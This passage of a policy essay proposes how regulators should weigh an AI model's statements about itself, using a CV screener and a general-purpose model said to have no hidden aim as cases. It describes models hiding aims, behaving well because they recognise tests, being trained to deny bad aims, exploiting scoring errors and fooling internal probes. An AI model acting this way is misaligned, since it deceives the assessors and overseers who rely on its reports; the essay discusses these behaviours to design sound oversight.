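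Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, and that internal evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. On either paper's account, behavioural tests are enough to settle whether a CV screener is biased.

The main disagreement is about what regulators should approve. Approving one use at a time works well for bias, which can differ between uses. But a hidden aim in a general-purpose model would carry over to every product built on it. Checks on each use could limit the damage without revealing the aim.

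The comparison with surgeons is also weaker here. Seth and Sankarapu note that aviation and medical devices fail in comparatively well-understood ways, within limits set by physics or chemistry. Medicine's own record on AI also gives reason for caution. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States had a forward-looking study of their performance after release.

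Calibrated verification is therefore the better basis for approving a CV screener, though Seth and Sankarapu are right that it can't show that the screener has no hidden aim. Internal evidence can't yet show that either, so any workable rule must let an assessor leave the question open.

### A graded rule

A regulator could make the required corroboration depend on what the model has said. The rule below is a proposal, not existing law.

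| What the model says | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| It admits a fault | An investigation of that fault, in every case |
| It states or denies something measurable, such as an error rate or bias | Measurements of the finished product's behaviour |
| It reports a past action | A record that the model and its software could not alter |
| It gives a reason for a decision | Repeated decisions with the stated reason changed |
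| It denies a high-stakes property that tests cannot rule out, such as a hidden aim | Behavioural evidence, internal evidence and training records together |
| It describes its feelings or experience | Nothing, because the statement plays no part in the decision |

A model's denial is never sufficient evidence on its own. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading scheme likewise gives an AI agent's own account the lowest grade, zero. The evidence for a conclusion is only as good as the weakest record the conclusion depends on. An assessor can check whether a conclusion depends on the model's denial by removing the denial from the file. If the remaining records don't support the conclusion, the file needs more evidence.

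Admissions are treated differently because they are usually less common and often easy to test. If the admission is that the screener penalises gaps in employment, the assessor can remove the gaps from a few hundred CVs and see whether the rankings change. Testing an admission like this takes an hour or two and could confirm a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

High-stakes denials require corroboration from behavioural tests, probes of the model's internal activity, and training records, because each has a different weakness. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. A probe may miss kinds of deception that were absent from its training examples. Training records can reveal that developers rewarded a model for denying bad aims, or that it learned to exploit errors in its scoring, but they do not show what aims it ended up with. Evidence of a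 problem from any one source is enough to require an investigation, but a reassuring conclusion needs support from all three.

If the evidence can't settle the claim, the assessor should say so in the certificate or report. Failing to find a hidden aim doesn't prove that there is none, and the assessor can judge how strongly it supports that conclusion only by knowing how often the methods detect hidden aims.

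Conformity assessments should exclude a model's statements about its feelings, because product law governs what a system does, and no one can yet check such statements. This applies equally to statements that it suffers and statements that it feels nothing. Developers can still study these statements in a separate welfare assessment. The exclusion does not cover a model's stated confidence or its remarks about being tested.

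### What must accompany a self-report

A provider that puts a model's answers in its technical file should include enough information for someone else to repeat the interview and judge the result. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognise tests, proposes a similar record for evaluations in general. For self-reports, the file should contain:

- The exact questions, the full answers and the system prompt. A summary could hide a leading question.
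- The sampling method, meaning how many times the provider asked, with what settings, and which answers it left out. If it asked 520 times and reports 500 denials, the missing 20 may be admissions.
- The model version, the date, and any tools or surrounding software. Without these, an update could make the answers obsolete without anyone noticing.
- Any training that taught the model what to say on the subject, including training to confess.
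- The known error rates for the question, with a description of the models used to measure them. If nobody has measured them, the file should say "unknown".
- A control question about AI systems in general.
- The claim that the provider thinks the answers support, in its narrowest form.

The control question is based on Blandfort's experiments. After asking the screener how often it would favour one group of applicants, the provider asks how often "capable AI agents in general" would do so. If the first answer does not predict the screener's measured behaviour better than the second, it adds no information specific to the screener.

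### The CV screener

Suppose the provider's file contains 500 answers in which the model denies ethnic bias. Under the rule, they stay in the file as the model's answers but don't count towards the requirement. The provider must test the rankings for this bias.

It might limit the difference in shortlisting rates to one percentage point and submit pairs of applications that differ only in the names. If changing the name changes the decision in 4% of pairs, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(0.04/n), where n is the number of pairs. With 1,500 pairs, that is about one percentage point, which is too wide to show that a small difference is within the limit. With 6,000 pairs, it is about half a point, so a screener with a measured difference of 0.4 points would pass, while a difference of 0.7 would be inconclusive.

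The provider should repeat the test for each job type and language for which it wants to sell the screener. It can use the screener's statements about which applications are hardest for it to judge to change the order of the tests, but not to skip any.

The rule also covers the screener's explanations. If its stated reason for rejecting an applicant is that she had no driving licence, the assessor can add a licence to her CV and resubmit it several times. If the screener still rejects her every time, the missing licence did not determine the result, and recruiters should not rely on such explanations.

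If the screener passes the tests but its output describes a bias in its own decisions, the assessor should test for that specific bias. If it passes again, the provider can sell it. The certificate should list the jobs, languages and model version tested, and the provider should set in advance the difference in live shortlisting rates that would trigger an investigation or withdrawal. None of this requires access to the model's internals.

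### A general-purpose model said to have no hidden aim

Suppose a developer states that its new general-purpose model has no hidden aim, and the model agrees. The model's agreement adds no evidence, and other evidence is much harder to obtain than in the screener's case.

The behavioural evidence should include tests where the model could gain by misbehaving. Where possible, evaluators should run these tests both normally and while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and compare the results with records of real use. The training records should show what the developer rewarded, any known cases where the model exploited scoring errors, and any examples that taught it to deny having aims of its own.

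For internal evidence, the assessor needs methods with known detection rates. An AI investigator using Shenoy and colleagues' adapter found the planted flaw in 59% of attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having such a flaw, and an assessor checks all the investigator's guesses and confirms none. If a model without the flaw would always give that result, the chance of a flaw falls to about 4%, which is a useful reduction but far from proof that the flaw is absent.

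A hidden aim from the model's original training would probably be harder to find. In another experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, models with an adapter described two planted behaviours in 22% to 26% of answers when researchers had added the behaviours after training the adapter. When the behaviours were already in the model used to train the adapter, the figure was 8% to 10%.

With today's methods, the assessor should therefore conclude that the claim is unsettled. The assessor could report that specified tests, which detect a stated share of planted aims, found no hidden aim in this version. The developer could publish that sentence but could not shorten it to "no hidden aim".

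An unsettled claim need not keep the model off the market. The regulator can ask what the model could do if it had a hidden aim, and require controls such as limited permissions, monitoring and human approval of important actions. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish evidence about such controls from evidence about the model. If the controls hold, they limit the risk whatever the model's aims are. A company might then use the model to draft job advertisements but not to run the system that monitors other AI models.

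### Cost, secrecy, immature methods and training to the test

Smaller companies may object to the cost. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that assurance they can't afford would leave gaps in the market. Desai's firm sells such assurance, but the warning goes against its commercial interest. Testing the CV screener on 6,000 pairs takes about as much computing as screening 12,000 real applicants. The expensive requirements apply only to high-stakes claims that a model lacks some property, and these mostly concern a few large developers. A developer shouldn't be able to avoid the requirements by making no claim, so the regulator must decide which properties need evidence.

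Developers of large models will worry more about trade secrets. Seth and Sankarapu propose running the checks in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where the evaluator can reproduce results without taking away the model or its training data. They think this is feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters but not yet for those above about 400 billion, so the largest models would need supervised access on the developer's premises. If a developer still withholds the evidence, a regulator could treat the claim as unsettled. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply a similar principle, "unknown is not independent", when they limit an audit's grade for independence because a company won't disclose which components its system shares with the auditor's.

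The objection that internal methods are immature is largely correct. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace weak behavioural assurance with internal assurance that is equally weak but looks more scientific. Yoo studied one form of this risk by measuring whether audit reports rely on internal evidence from the wrong case. Combining several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. A regulator should therefore require internal evidence for these claims without treating it as proof, and accept that "unsettled" may be the usual verdict for some years. If that remains true, Seth and Sankarapu recommend that governments narrow the claims they ask developers to support, which is better than accepting weak evidence for strong claims.

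Publishing a test also gives providers a reason to train for it. A provider could teach its model to give the same denial under every wording, or to produce activations that satisfy a known probe. The rule removes one reason to do this, because even a consistent denial gets no credit. The rule could still tempt a provider to suppress admissions, so the main tests must not depend on what the model says. Assessors should also keep some test cases and planted flaws secret and replace them regularly, because a provider that trains its screener to rank unfamiliar pairs of applications alike makes it fairer.

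### Which rules could carry it

The part of the rule that covers CV screeners would fit best in harmonised standards, because most providers of these tools assess their own systems. The European standard on bias could state that a model's answers about itself are not a measurement of discrimination. A provider could then no longer list 500 of a model's denials that it discriminates under "bias testing" and claim to follow the standard. The high-risk duties have been delayed until December 2027, which leaves some time to add this provision.

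For facial recognition systems that go to a notified body, guidance for those bodies could include the deletion test, the list of accompanying information, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's requirement that a named person with authority to withhold the opinion sign it. AI tools could supply evidence but not the verdict. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, already applies to bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it covers auditors' impartiality but not whether an auditor uses the same AI model as the system under audit, or whether someone could have altered the evidence.

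For general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice could require developers to report what share of planted aims their methods detect, and to list the claims they could not confirm or refute. Companies that sign the Code already send the AI Office a report on each model, so this would add a section to an existing document.

The quickest opportunity to require corroboration is in the United States. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards could forbid staff and auditors to rely on a model's denials and require them to investigate its admissions. However, the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for completing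 the audits. Desai adds that the underlying accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires, so a company could adopt the rule but hire an auditor who never checks whether anyone follows it.
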